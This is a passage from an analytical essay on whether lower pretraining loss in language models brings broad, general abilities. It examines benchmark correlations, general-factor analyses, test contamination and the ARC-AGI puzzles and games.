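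Han and colleagues acknowledge that their result has limits. Lower loss still tended to go with better results across their models, and each group had at most ten models. In the largest models they trained, with 4 billion parameters, the setting that gave the lowest loss also gave the best results after fine-tuning. They add that in very large models with long training, a much lower loss may matter more than adaptability.

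Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied weight decay, but found that it hardly mattered. They tested models straight after pretraining, whereas Han and colleagues saw the advantage after further training. This could explain the conflict, because two models can be equally good at prediction and still differ in how easily they learn something new. *Nexus* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the finding that equal loss on the same data brings equal scores. It introduces a training algorithm that, on the same data, reaches nearly the same pretraining loss as standard ones but gives better benchmark scores, in models with up to 2.3 billion parameters. If other teams can reproduce this, the finding will hold only among the training methods in common use.

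Chemistry provides a clearer case of loss falling without later performance improving. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained small models to fill in missing symbols in strings that represent molecules, then used them to predict properties such as activity against HIV. Larger models usually did better. But when the team trained one model for longer, its loss kept falling while its performance after fine-tuning soon levelled off. When they left the model unchanged and trained only a linear layer on top of it, performance on 26 of the 36 tasks tended to get worse as the loss fell. These models had at most about 200 million parameters and were not trained on ordinary prose, so they are weak evidence about chatbots, but they show that a network can keep improving at its training task after it has stopped learning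 anything useful for another.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) recommends using measures specific to each task to forecast performance. It argues that pretraining loss can stop being informative about an ability long before the ability stops changing.

### A claimed ceiling on knowledge

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, makes the stronger claim that bigger models stop improving on tasks requiring knowledge even though their loss keeps falling. The evidence comes from two older families of models, OPT and Pythia. On 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, the OPT models' accuracy stayed at 19 to 20 per cent from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, while their loss on the questions fell from 3.1 to 2.1. On arithmetic, however, accuracy rose from 2.4 to 31 per cent.

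A score of 20 per cent on questions with four options is below chance, which suggests that the models had not begun to solve the task, rather than that they had reached a ceiling. Du and colleagues also found that MMLU scores stayed flat until the loss fell to a certain level, then rose as it fell further. The falling loss doesn't show that the models were gaining knowledge of the subjects tested. If Marín measured loss on the letter of the correct option, a model that split its probability equally among the four letters would have a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The best OPT model's loss was still well above that, so learning the format of the test could explain the whole improvement.

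There are other reasons for caution. Questions on abstract algebra test more than knowledge. With 250 questions, each score has a margin of error of about five points. In a second experiment in the same paper, two of the OPT models score 50 and 44 per cent on MMLU, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and says that newer models might behave differently. They evidently do, since GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in the ten-ability assessment. The experiments still show that the loss on a set of answers can fall a long way without any gain in accuracy, as it did for Mamba on ARC-Challenge.

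### Emergence and the scoring rule

Researchers call a skill emergent when smaller models seem to lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have forecast it from the smaller ones. Task scores stay flat as models grow, then rise suddenly. If this is common, smooth loss curves are little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do.

Du and colleagues discuss an objection by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. For example, a test might give credit for a ten-token answer only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

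| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

A model in the first row would most likely score zero on a test of 100 such questions, and a researcher might conclude that it lacked the skill. By the third row, the skill seems to have appeared suddenly. A researcher who scored the same models token by token would see steady improvement.

The objection convincingly explains some jumps, but those jumps still matter. Someone who needs a telephone number can't use one with only eight correct digits, so for practical purposes the change from 11 to 60 per cent is as abrupt as it looks.

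Forecasting task scores also remains difficult. Suppose researchers predict from small models that a larger one will get between 93 and 97 per cent of tokens right. That forecast is precise, but if errors are independent, it means the model could get anywhere from 48 to 74 per cent of ten-token answers entirely right.

Some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, scores on eight benchmarks rose from the start of training, while scores on MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so scoring it doesn't involve multiplying the probabilities of many tokens. The team rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any amount, but this measure also stayed at chance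 until the same loss. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. It improved earlier, but only toward 0.75, the value for a model that gives four options equal probability. The question format doesn't explain the delay either, since scores on RACE, a reading test with a very similar format, rose from the start. Du and colleagues think that the four late benchmarks are harder.

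There is little evidence for the threshold, because only the three long training runs crossed it. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks. Losses on different text also aren't comparable, so 2.2 nats can't be used as a milestone for other models.

Krajewski and colleagues predicted scores well on tasks where smaller models were already above chance. They did not try to predict when scores at chance would begin to rise, which someone would need to know to forecast a new ability. Continuous measures such as OpenAI's mean log pass rate help when small models succeed occasionally, but not when the probability of the right answer stays the same, as with MMLU.

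### What the training data imply for premise 2

The evidence supports premise 2 as a tendency. Among models trained on the same text by ordinary methods, those with lower loss have higher average scores on tasks that models have started to solve. They don't score higher on every task, and losses aren't a valid way to rank models trained on different text. Chinchilla and Gopher roughly meet the conditions for comparison because they were trained on similar text, but models from different companies usually don't.

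On the coverage reading, the training data should determine which scores improve when the loss falls. The formula by Mayilvahanan and colleagues is consistent with this, because the lowest reachable loss on a benchmark, E_test, depends on what the model was trained on. If E_test is high because the training text hardly covers the subject, a larger model trained on the same text will approach that loss but not go below it.

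Very different networks reach the same scores at the same loss. This would make sense if they were all acquiring the same general abilities, but identical training text could equally give them the same patchwork of skills. Supporters of the general-ability reading can also argue that some text may just teach general abilities faster, as a good textbook gets a student to the same understanding sooner.

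To test whether higher scores come from general abilities or from the training text's coverage of the subject, researchers could train two series of models, one on a broad collection and one on the same collection with nearly all the chemistry removed. They could then compare how the two series' scores change as loss falls, using chemistry problems that state the necessary facts. If the models are acquiring general abilities, the second series should gradually catch up, because reasoning learned elsewhere would make up for the missing examples. If the scores depend on coverage, the gap should persist however low the loss on other text becomes. Existing comparisons, mostly of models with well under 10 billion parameters, show that changing the training text shifts the curve of task score against loss, but they don't show whether the curves converge at lower losses.

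## Checking whether scores on different tasks rise together, and why

Among models trained on the same text, those with lower loss have higher average scores, but premise 3 also requires the gains to be broad. One way to check is to see whether models that do better on one benchmark also do better on others. Psychologists have studied the same question in people for over a century, and researchers have recently applied the psychologists' method, factor analysis, to language models. These researchers agree that scores on different tasks rise together, but it is harder to explain why.

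### From a table of scores to a general factor

A factor analysis starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. The researcher rescales every column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts a coding test and a history test in the same units, and then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means they lie on a falling straight line. If every correlation is positive, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

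The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, for weights of a fixed overall size. Its share of the total variation shows how well one number per model can stand in for the whole table. If all K benchmarks have the same correlation r with one another, and r is not negative, the share is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

For twelve benchmarks with correlations of 0.73, the first component explains 75 per cent of the variance. For unrelated benchmarks, it explains 8 per cent if there are twelve and 25 per cent if there are four. Using fewer benchmarks therefore makes the first component look stronger.

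Factor analysis in the strict sense also allows for what is peculiar to each test. With a single factor, the model is

score = loading × factor + remainder

- The factor is a hidden quantity with one value for each model.
- The loading is how strongly a particular benchmark depends on the factor.
- The remainder is everything specific to that benchmark, such as odd wording or mislabelled answers.

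An analysis can include several factors, and a factor is general if every benchmark has a substantial positive loading on it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis does not separate out the quirks of individual tests, so they end up in the estimate of ability. Studies also differ in whether they report a factor's share of all the variation or only of the variation that the benchmarks have in common. The percentages below are therefore not directly comparable across studies.

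### What a general factor means in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, explains this. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human tests at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor's share of the variation at 40 to 50 per cent. Researchers have found similar factors in dogs and orangutans.

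*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g from psychological g. Psychometric g is a statistical pattern in test scores, and it is very well established. Different sets of tests give nearly the same g, and it predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. Psychological g is a proposed single capacity that causes the pattern, and psychologists still dispute whether it exists.

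Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative in 1916, in which each test draws on many small, separate processes and different tests share some of them. Suppose a mind has 1,000 independent skills and each test draws on 700 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 490 skills, and their scores correlate at about 490/700, or 0.7. Yet someone who is good at one skill would be no more likely to be good at any other. In another theory, mutualism, abilities start out separate and help one another develop, as reading helps a child learn history.

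A general factor also describes how test-takers differ from each other, not how able they are. If a hundred models all scored between 1 and 5 per cent, but in the same order on every test, the general factor would be very strong. Ilić and Gignac note that most people use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a level of ability, usually the human level, while Gignac has proposed using it to mean the positive manifold. Under his usage, even weak models could have general intelligence. A strong general factor therefore doesn't support premise 4, which is about the level of ability that scaling will reach.

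### How closely the scores of language models agree

Ilić and Gignac took the scores of 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The correlations between scores on twelve tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics were all positive and averaged 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation, more than is usual in people. The researchers had expected four narrower factors beneath it, matching four human abilities, but that structure did not fit the data. They found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge and reading.

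Measurement explains part of the difference from people. Models don't get tired, and half of the tests had about 300 questions or more, so chance affected their scores less than it affects people's. The tests were also alike. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, and the three that measured specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 to 0.99. None tested spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac reply that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

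They called their finding "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement (expertise acquired through training). Krakauer, however, describes them as choosing achievement. Leaving the question open was reasonable, because a test shows intelligence in their sense only if its problems are new to the test-taker, and nobody had checked which problems the 591 models had already seen.

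Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared more varied benchmarks. It sorted them into mathematics, coding, reasoning and a mixed category, and calculated rank correlations, which measure how similarly two benchmarks rank the models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. (Epoch's write-up swaps the two figures in one place.) So a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. However, some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and five models ranked at random would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 per cent of the time.

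This agreement justifies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. No model has been tested on all of them, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones replace them. The index therefore uses the scores of models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is, and gives a model more credit for doing well on harder ones.

As a simplified example, suppose that a model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), and that model A scores 88 per cent on benchmark X and 50 per cent on benchmark Y. Y must then be 2 units harder than X. Model B has never taken X, but it scores 73 per cent on Y, which makes it 1 unit more able than A. B's predicted score on X is therefore 95 per cent. A chain of overlapping benchmarks can connect models released years apart in this way, which makes the index useful for following progress over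 time. These comparisons are valid only if the benchmarks that are harder for one model are also harder for the others.

A single number doesn't capture all the differences between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index and found that the first component, whose weights were all positive and fairly even, accounted for about half the variation. The second component was only borderline distinguishable from what random data would give. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating software over many steps but poor at vision and very advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

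### How a trend can look like an ability

All these samples mix small models with large ones, and most mix old models with new ones. An invented example with four models and two tests shows how such mixing alone can produce a strong general factor.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 20 | 22 |
| Old B | 22 | 20 |
| New A | 78 | 80 |
| New B | 80 | 78 |

Across all four models, the correlation between the two test scores is 0.998, and the first component accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation. But within each generation, the model that is better at one test is worse at the other, so the correlation is −1. The overall correlation arises because the generation affects both scores, which statisticians call confounding.

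Both correlations are correct, but they apply to different questions. Someone choosing between the two new models needs to know that their strengths differ. The argument from scaling laws is about the change from one generation to the next, and both scores did rise by 58 points. But the overall correlation would be 0.998 whether the new models were larger, trained on more text about both subjects, or tuned separately for each test.

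Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own data. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for their ranking to differ from one test to another.

### Removing the effects of size and date

Researchers can try to remove a confounder by predicting each score from it and analysing the differences between the actual and predicted scores. If the confounder is size, they check whether a model that does better than expected for its size on one task also does so on the others.

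Kearns did this for 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems. Krakauer adjusted for release date, using 19 well-known models and five benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did the same with a leaderboard from July 2026, which listed many models several times under different reasoning settings. Of these configurations, 421 had enough scores to be included, but the factor analysis used only the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

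| Study | Adjusted for | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Number of parameters | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Model size and date account for part of the agreement, but most of it remains. How much they account for is uncertain, especially in Zhu's study. The drop of 14.9 percentage points has a 95 per cent interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7, so there may have been no drop. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

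Kearns suspected that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the common variation, and size explained nearly half of the differences between models on that factor. A new method that accounts for size, and also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve, gave two large factors instead, with 41 and 36 per cent. But rescaling alone gave almost the same split. The single dominant factor therefore seems to disappear because of the rescaling rather than because the method accounts for size.

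Two studies that predicted models' scores show that scores on other tasks hold information that size and release date do not. Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted how the highest-scoring models would do on it. The average squared error was 3.56 when the prediction used only the number of parameters, and 1.47 when it used principal components of the other 18 tasks. Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work. Release date and scale explained 46 per cent of the differences between models, while the plain average of a model's other eleven scores explained 77 per cent.

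Using three factors instead of the plain average raised Zhu's figure from 77 to 81 per cent. This suggests that the benchmarks measure more than one thing, although the advantage disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees. The professional tasks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

What remains after these adjustments may not be a general ability. Two models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text, and many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of the same original. But if larger models do better because scale gives them a general ability, adjusting for size removes the effect of that ability too. Zhu makes a similar point about release date, since newer models really are better. Adjusting for size or date can therefore show that a trend doesn't fully explain why scores rise together,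 but it can't show what produced the trend.

### Whether the factor is breaking up

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose while developers were mainly building larger models and fell once they began to specialise. The evidence comes from separate analyses of successive periods, using MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
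|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in the last period. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension appeared, separating models that search deeply for a solution from models that recall a great deal.

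Four models are far too few to show this. Even random scores for four models on four benchmarks would on average give a first component with more than half the variation, so 64 per cent means little. Krakauer acknowledges in the appendix that the result for this period cannot be tested. The drop between the first two periods has somewhat better support, because a fifth benchmark, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, gives a similar drop, from 92 to 77 per cent. But that comparison has only seven models from each period.

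Benchmarks that have become too easy could also explain the decline. When most models score above 90 per cent on a test, the remaining differences between them are small and partly due to chance, which lowers the correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before. Zhu's data are from well after reasoning models arrived and include harder benchmarks. The average correlation there is 0.79, and a standard comparison with random data supports only one factor, both before and after adjusting for date. Reasoning models therefore probably did not end the general pattern, though they may have weakened it.

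Krakauer also reports that once the first component is removed, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks turn negative. He takes this as evidence that getting better at one kind of task makes a model worse at another, but the arithmetic makes negative correlations almost inevitable. The first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. For five tests with equal variation, the average correlation must be −1/4, and Krakauer found −0.24. The overall negative pattern is therefore no evidence of a trade-off, though the details may still be informative, since the two hardest benchmarks, MATH and GPQA Diamond, kept a positive correlation of 0.59.

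### Explaining the agreement

The similarity of the benchmarks explains part of the agreement. In Kearns's data, the highest correlation, 0.93, is between two tasks that both require looking up attributes in a list of objects. The correlation is only 0.11 between judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible and working out who is lying in a chain of statements. The leaderboard presented all 19 tasks as multiple-choice questions, so a model that handled this format badly would have lost marks on every one. But similarity can't explain why Epoch AI's correlations were nearly as high across categories as within them.

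Another possibility is that scores rise together because developers work on many abilities at once. Epoch AI contrasts this "contingent" world with a "deep" one, where a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In the contingent world, each ability needs separate work, and developers work on them all because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

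Epoch AI counts the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world. If a single ability were behind both software tasks and advanced mathematics, one might expect Anthropic's concentration on software to have made its models exceptional at mathematics too, but it did not. The large sums developers spend on specialised training data are stronger evidence, although Epoch AI adds that training on such data might carry over to other tasks.

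Developers' separate efforts to improve each skill can't be the whole explanation either. In experiments by Du and colleagues, scores on many benchmarks rose together within a single training run as the model saw more text and its loss fell. The mixture of training text stayed the same throughout, so the gains didn't come from adding data for particular skills, such as mathematics or reading, partway through.

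The remaining explanations, shared training data and shared ability, are the hardest to separate. A larger training set usually contains more text about law, chemistry and programming alike, so a model trained on it could improve in all three without learning anything they have in common. This resembles Thomson's theory of human intelligence, except that his theory requires the tests to share skills, while a larger training set can raise two scores together even if the tests share none. The theory of Michaud and colleagues, in which scaling adds separate skills from most to least frequent, would also produce a general factor, because models scaled further would have more skills of almost every kind.

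Supporters of a shared ability can point to the tests that depend most on the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found that a set of questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics had the highest loading, 0.96, above every test of general knowledge. They suggest that a model which is more precise, and better at catching errors in a long calculation, would also do better on other tests. This is plausible, but developers who put more effort into mathematics may also have put more into everything else. Ilić and Gignac also found that the factor for knowledge and reading stopped rising with model size at about 15 to 20 billion parameters, while the general factor kept rising slowly. Larger models evidently gained something besides knowledge, unless their developers also trained them on more mathematics.

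On current evidence, a general factor supports premise 3 only in a limited sense. Models improve across the kinds of task that people build benchmarks for, even when the tasks look quite different. But most of those tasks are also ones that training data cover and developers care about. If a shared ability is responsible, developers can expect some improvement on tasks they never worked on. If the contingent account is right, all abilities may continue to improve, but every percentage point "must be paid for", as Epoch AI puts it.

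### What a scale built on models can miss

A benchmark affects a general factor only if models differ on it. In the ten-ability assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. Scores that don't vary have no correlation with other scores, so a researcher has to leave that ability out. The remaining abilities could then produce an almost perfect general factor even though all the models lack an ability that every healthy adult has.

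The same can happen with tasks that are easy for people but hard for models. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles such as the first ARC-AGI set, but close to chance on graduate-level science questions. Many language models have shown the opposite pattern, though the strongest recent ones have largely caught up on the puzzles. Suppose a person scores 95 per cent on the puzzles and 25 per cent on the science questions, while a model scores 10 and 70. An index that gives each benchmark a single difficulty can't represent both orders of difficulty. An index built only from models' scores will rate the puzzles as very hard, and the data won't show that a typical ten-year-old could solve many of them.

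The index can still be a valid way to compare models with one another. But a high value doesn't mean that a model has every ability of a person who would get the same value, and models that score higher on the general factor need not be closer to having human abilities. Adding more benchmarks helps only if some of them test abilities that models lack. Most models score near zero on such benchmarks at first, so these benchmarks would contribute little to the index until some models began to succeed.

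### Changing one ability and watching the others

All the explanations predict positive correlations, so finding more correlations of the same kind won't distinguish between them. An experiment could do so by giving some copies of one pretrained model extra training in a single field, such as mathematics, and other copies the same amount of extra training on ordinary text, to control for the effects of training longer. Researchers would then test both groups in fields that share neither content nor format with the specialized material.

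If a single ability causes the general factor, researchers can use the loadings to predict how much the other scores should change. Suppose mathematics has a loading of 0.9 and reading comprehension one of 0.7, and the extra training raises mathematics scores by 0.9 standard deviations by improving the shared ability. Reading scores should then rise by about 0.7 standard deviations. If reading scores hardly change, the training improved something specific to mathematics, and the correlation between the two must have come from something else. One such failure would not rule out a shared ability, since this training may not have improved it. But if researchers repeated the experiment with several fields and only the trained field improved each time, the shared-ability explanation would become much less plausible.

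As an easier test, Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into the training data and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general dimension. It notes that outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual, and that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention than others. An independent group could avoid both problems by inventing a new kind of task after the models' training had ended and committing to publish the results whatever they were.

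The group would also need to compare models released at about the same time, to avoid the confounding in the two-generation example. It could then test how well a model's average on familiar benchmarks predicts its score on the new one. If the average predicted the new scores about as well as it predicts scores on another familiar benchmark, the general factor would extend beyond what developers train for. If the predictions became much worse as the tasks became less familiar, that would favour the coverage reading.

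## Testing on tasks that training did not emphasise

If lower loss improves performance on held-out tasks, which neither the training data nor the developers' tuning targeted, the improvement is hard to explain under the coverage reading. It would therefore be the strongest evidence for the general-ability reading.

Held-out tasks are hard to find when the training text is a large part of the internet. Suppose a kind of task appears once in every 10 billion tokens, so rarely that a person could read for a lifetime without meeting it. In the earlier worked example, the smaller model's 1.4 trillion training tokens would still contain about 140 examples, and the larger model's 14 trillion would contain about 1,400. A task that looks new to a researcher may therefore have appeared many times in training.

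- **Absent from the data.** Someone invented a card game after the developers had collected their text, and it works like no existing game.
- **Present but rare.** The task is to translate a language that has a few hundred pages online.
- **Aimed at.** The task is school mathematics, for which developers write or generate large numbers of practice problems.

Only gains on tasks absent from the training data clearly favour the reading that scaling produces general ability. Both readings predict gains on rare tasks, because larger models usually train on more text and so see more examples. Gains on tasks that developers targeted may reflect that effort rather than the falling loss. A task can change category within months once a benchmark for it becomes well known.

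Psychologists who study animals have a similar problem. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains that they have to consider an animal's previous training and its familiarity with the apparatus before they credit the animal with a skill. Companies usually treat a language model's training history as a trade secret.

### GPT-3 and tasks learned from a few examples

GPT-3 provided the first strong evidence for the general-ability reading. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI tested the model by putting a task description and some worked examples in the prompt, without changing its parameters, a method called few-shot learning. OpenAI ran the same tests on smaller versions of the model, so the results can be compared by size.

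| Task, with examples in the prompt | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | About half right | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | Under 10% | About 80% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (hardest set, chance 33%) | About 33% | About 40% |

The team searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17 of them, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation. But it got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right and under a tenth of five-digit ones. A person who knows the rule for addition does not lose accuracy so quickly as the numbers get longer.

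These questions were new to GPT-3, but the web text it was trained on is full of arithmetic. Its results show that a larger model can answer questions that weren't in its training data, but not that it can do a kind of task that was absent from that data.

### Leaked questions and practised tasks

A model can score well on a benchmark because the questions, sometimes with their answers, were in its training text. OpenAI tried to remove such overlaps before training GPT-3, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. OpenAI then compared scores on the questions that seemed free of overlap with scores on the full benchmarks and found little difference in most cases.

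*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) goes further than earlier checks, comparing all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test questions from 12 groups of benchmarks. It looks for identical passages, then near-duplicates, and finally tasks with the same meaning in different words. Checking the roughly five million possible pairs is manageable, but nobody could check a pretraining collection of 14 trillion tokens as closely. Even a perfect search for copies would not reveal whether a model had practised thousands of tasks of the same kind without seeing a single test question.

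In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared newer models with older ones that used as much training computation. The newer models often did better, but much of their advantage disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data before the test. This suggests that much of the advantage came from practice with the task rather than greater general ability. Apparent jumps in ability also faded as models got more practice, which suggests that some of the thresholds in earlier studies depended on how familiar models were with the kind of test.

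This finding undermines comparisons between generations of models more than it undermines scaling. If an older model catches up after brief practice, it may already have had the ability and lacked only familiarity with the test, or it may have learned the skill from scratch during practice. Either way, a gap between two models before practice is poor evidence that one is more general than the other.

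### Performance and the number of examples

Udandarao and colleagues counted how often particular concepts appeared in the training data of models that connect images with text. Such models can label a picture without special training for that test, and researchers had described this as "zero-shot" ability. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that accuracy on a concept followed a simple pattern:

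accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(f)

- f is the number of training examples that contain the concept.
- b is the gain from having ten times as many examples.
- a sets the overall level.

With an illustrative b of 10 points, a concept with 100 examples might score 40 per cent, one with 1,000 examples 50 per cent, and one with 10,000 examples 60 per cent. The first 10-point gain takes 900 more examples and the next takes 9,000. Concepts with no examples can't be placed on the curve, because zero has no logarithm, and the team left them out of its main graphs. When it added these concepts, they scored well below the others on average.

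The coverage reading predicts this pattern, but the pattern comes from a setting where coverage was bound to matter. A model cannot work out by reasoning which small brown bird people call a dunnock, so it has to have seen the name with the bird. Solving an unfamiliar puzzle may depend much less on having seen that particular puzzle before. The pattern also compares common and rare concepts, so it does not by itself show whether larger models need fewer examples of each. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, larger models did need fewer examples.

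### Puzzles designed to be new

The best-known test of models on tasks absent from their training is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official test puzzles are secret. The rules use only notions that people acquire very early in life, such as objects and simple geometry.

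By Chollet's figures, GPT-3 scored 0 per cent on ARC in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. A program that searched combinations of hand-written operations won the first public competition, in 2020, with about 20 per cent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that most approaches remained below that level until 2024.

Large gains came from methods that adapt to each puzzle while working on it. An entry in the 2024 competition scored 53.5 per cent by training briefly on each puzzle's examples. At the end of that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent.

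A moderate score doesn't require broad ability, however. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, reports that a system called CompressARC solves roughly 20 to 34 per cent of these puzzles with no pretraining. It looks for the shortest description of each puzzle in isolation. It solves only about 4 per cent of the puzzles in the second version. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports that a program without any neural network scored 13.33 per cent on that version's public puzzles. The paper is self-published, and scores on public puzzles are weaker evidence than scores on secret ones.

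The foundation released this second version in March 2025. It has the same format, but the rules have more steps, and people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. Tests with over 400 untrained people established that every puzzle was solvable. The best competition entry in 2025 scored 24 per cent, using a model with only 4 billion parameters and many artificial puzzles. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent.

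By then, the foundation no longer regarded the puzzles as new to the models. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could make a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, most of the secret puzzles would resemble at least one practice puzzle. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it quotes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 matched numbers to colours exactly as the ARC-AGI puzzles do, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

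This shows that Gemini 3 knew the format well, but not how much that knowledge raised its score. Even so, the puzzles had probably gone from being absent from training to being a target of it, so a high score on version 2 is weaker evidence of generality in 2026 than it would have been in 2019.

### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player sees the grid, can choose from a few actions, and is not told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player has learned in earlier ones.

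The designers took unusual care to keep the games different from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as separate programs for the two. This test resembles Sutskever's argument about compressing two files together. The 25 public games are for demonstration, and the 110 secret ones deliberately use different mechanics.

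The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that for each game, some ordinary people can complete it on their first attempt. An average person would not complete them all. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered including it only if at least two of them completed every level. Many games had six or more successful players.

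A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For each completed level it is, up to a cap,

level score = (h / a)²

- h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level.
- a is the number of actions the model took.

A model that takes 100 actions to complete a level that people complete in 10 scores 1 per cent for that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that matched people on the first level and completed none of the others would score 1/15, or 6.7 per cent. A model that did this in one game out of 13 and completed no levels in the other games would score 0.5 per cent, the best score at launch.

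Scores were that low partly because of how the foundation chose the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Tasks chosen for that reason will exaggerate how badly models handle novelty in general, so the later rise in scores is more informative than the starting point.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
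| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

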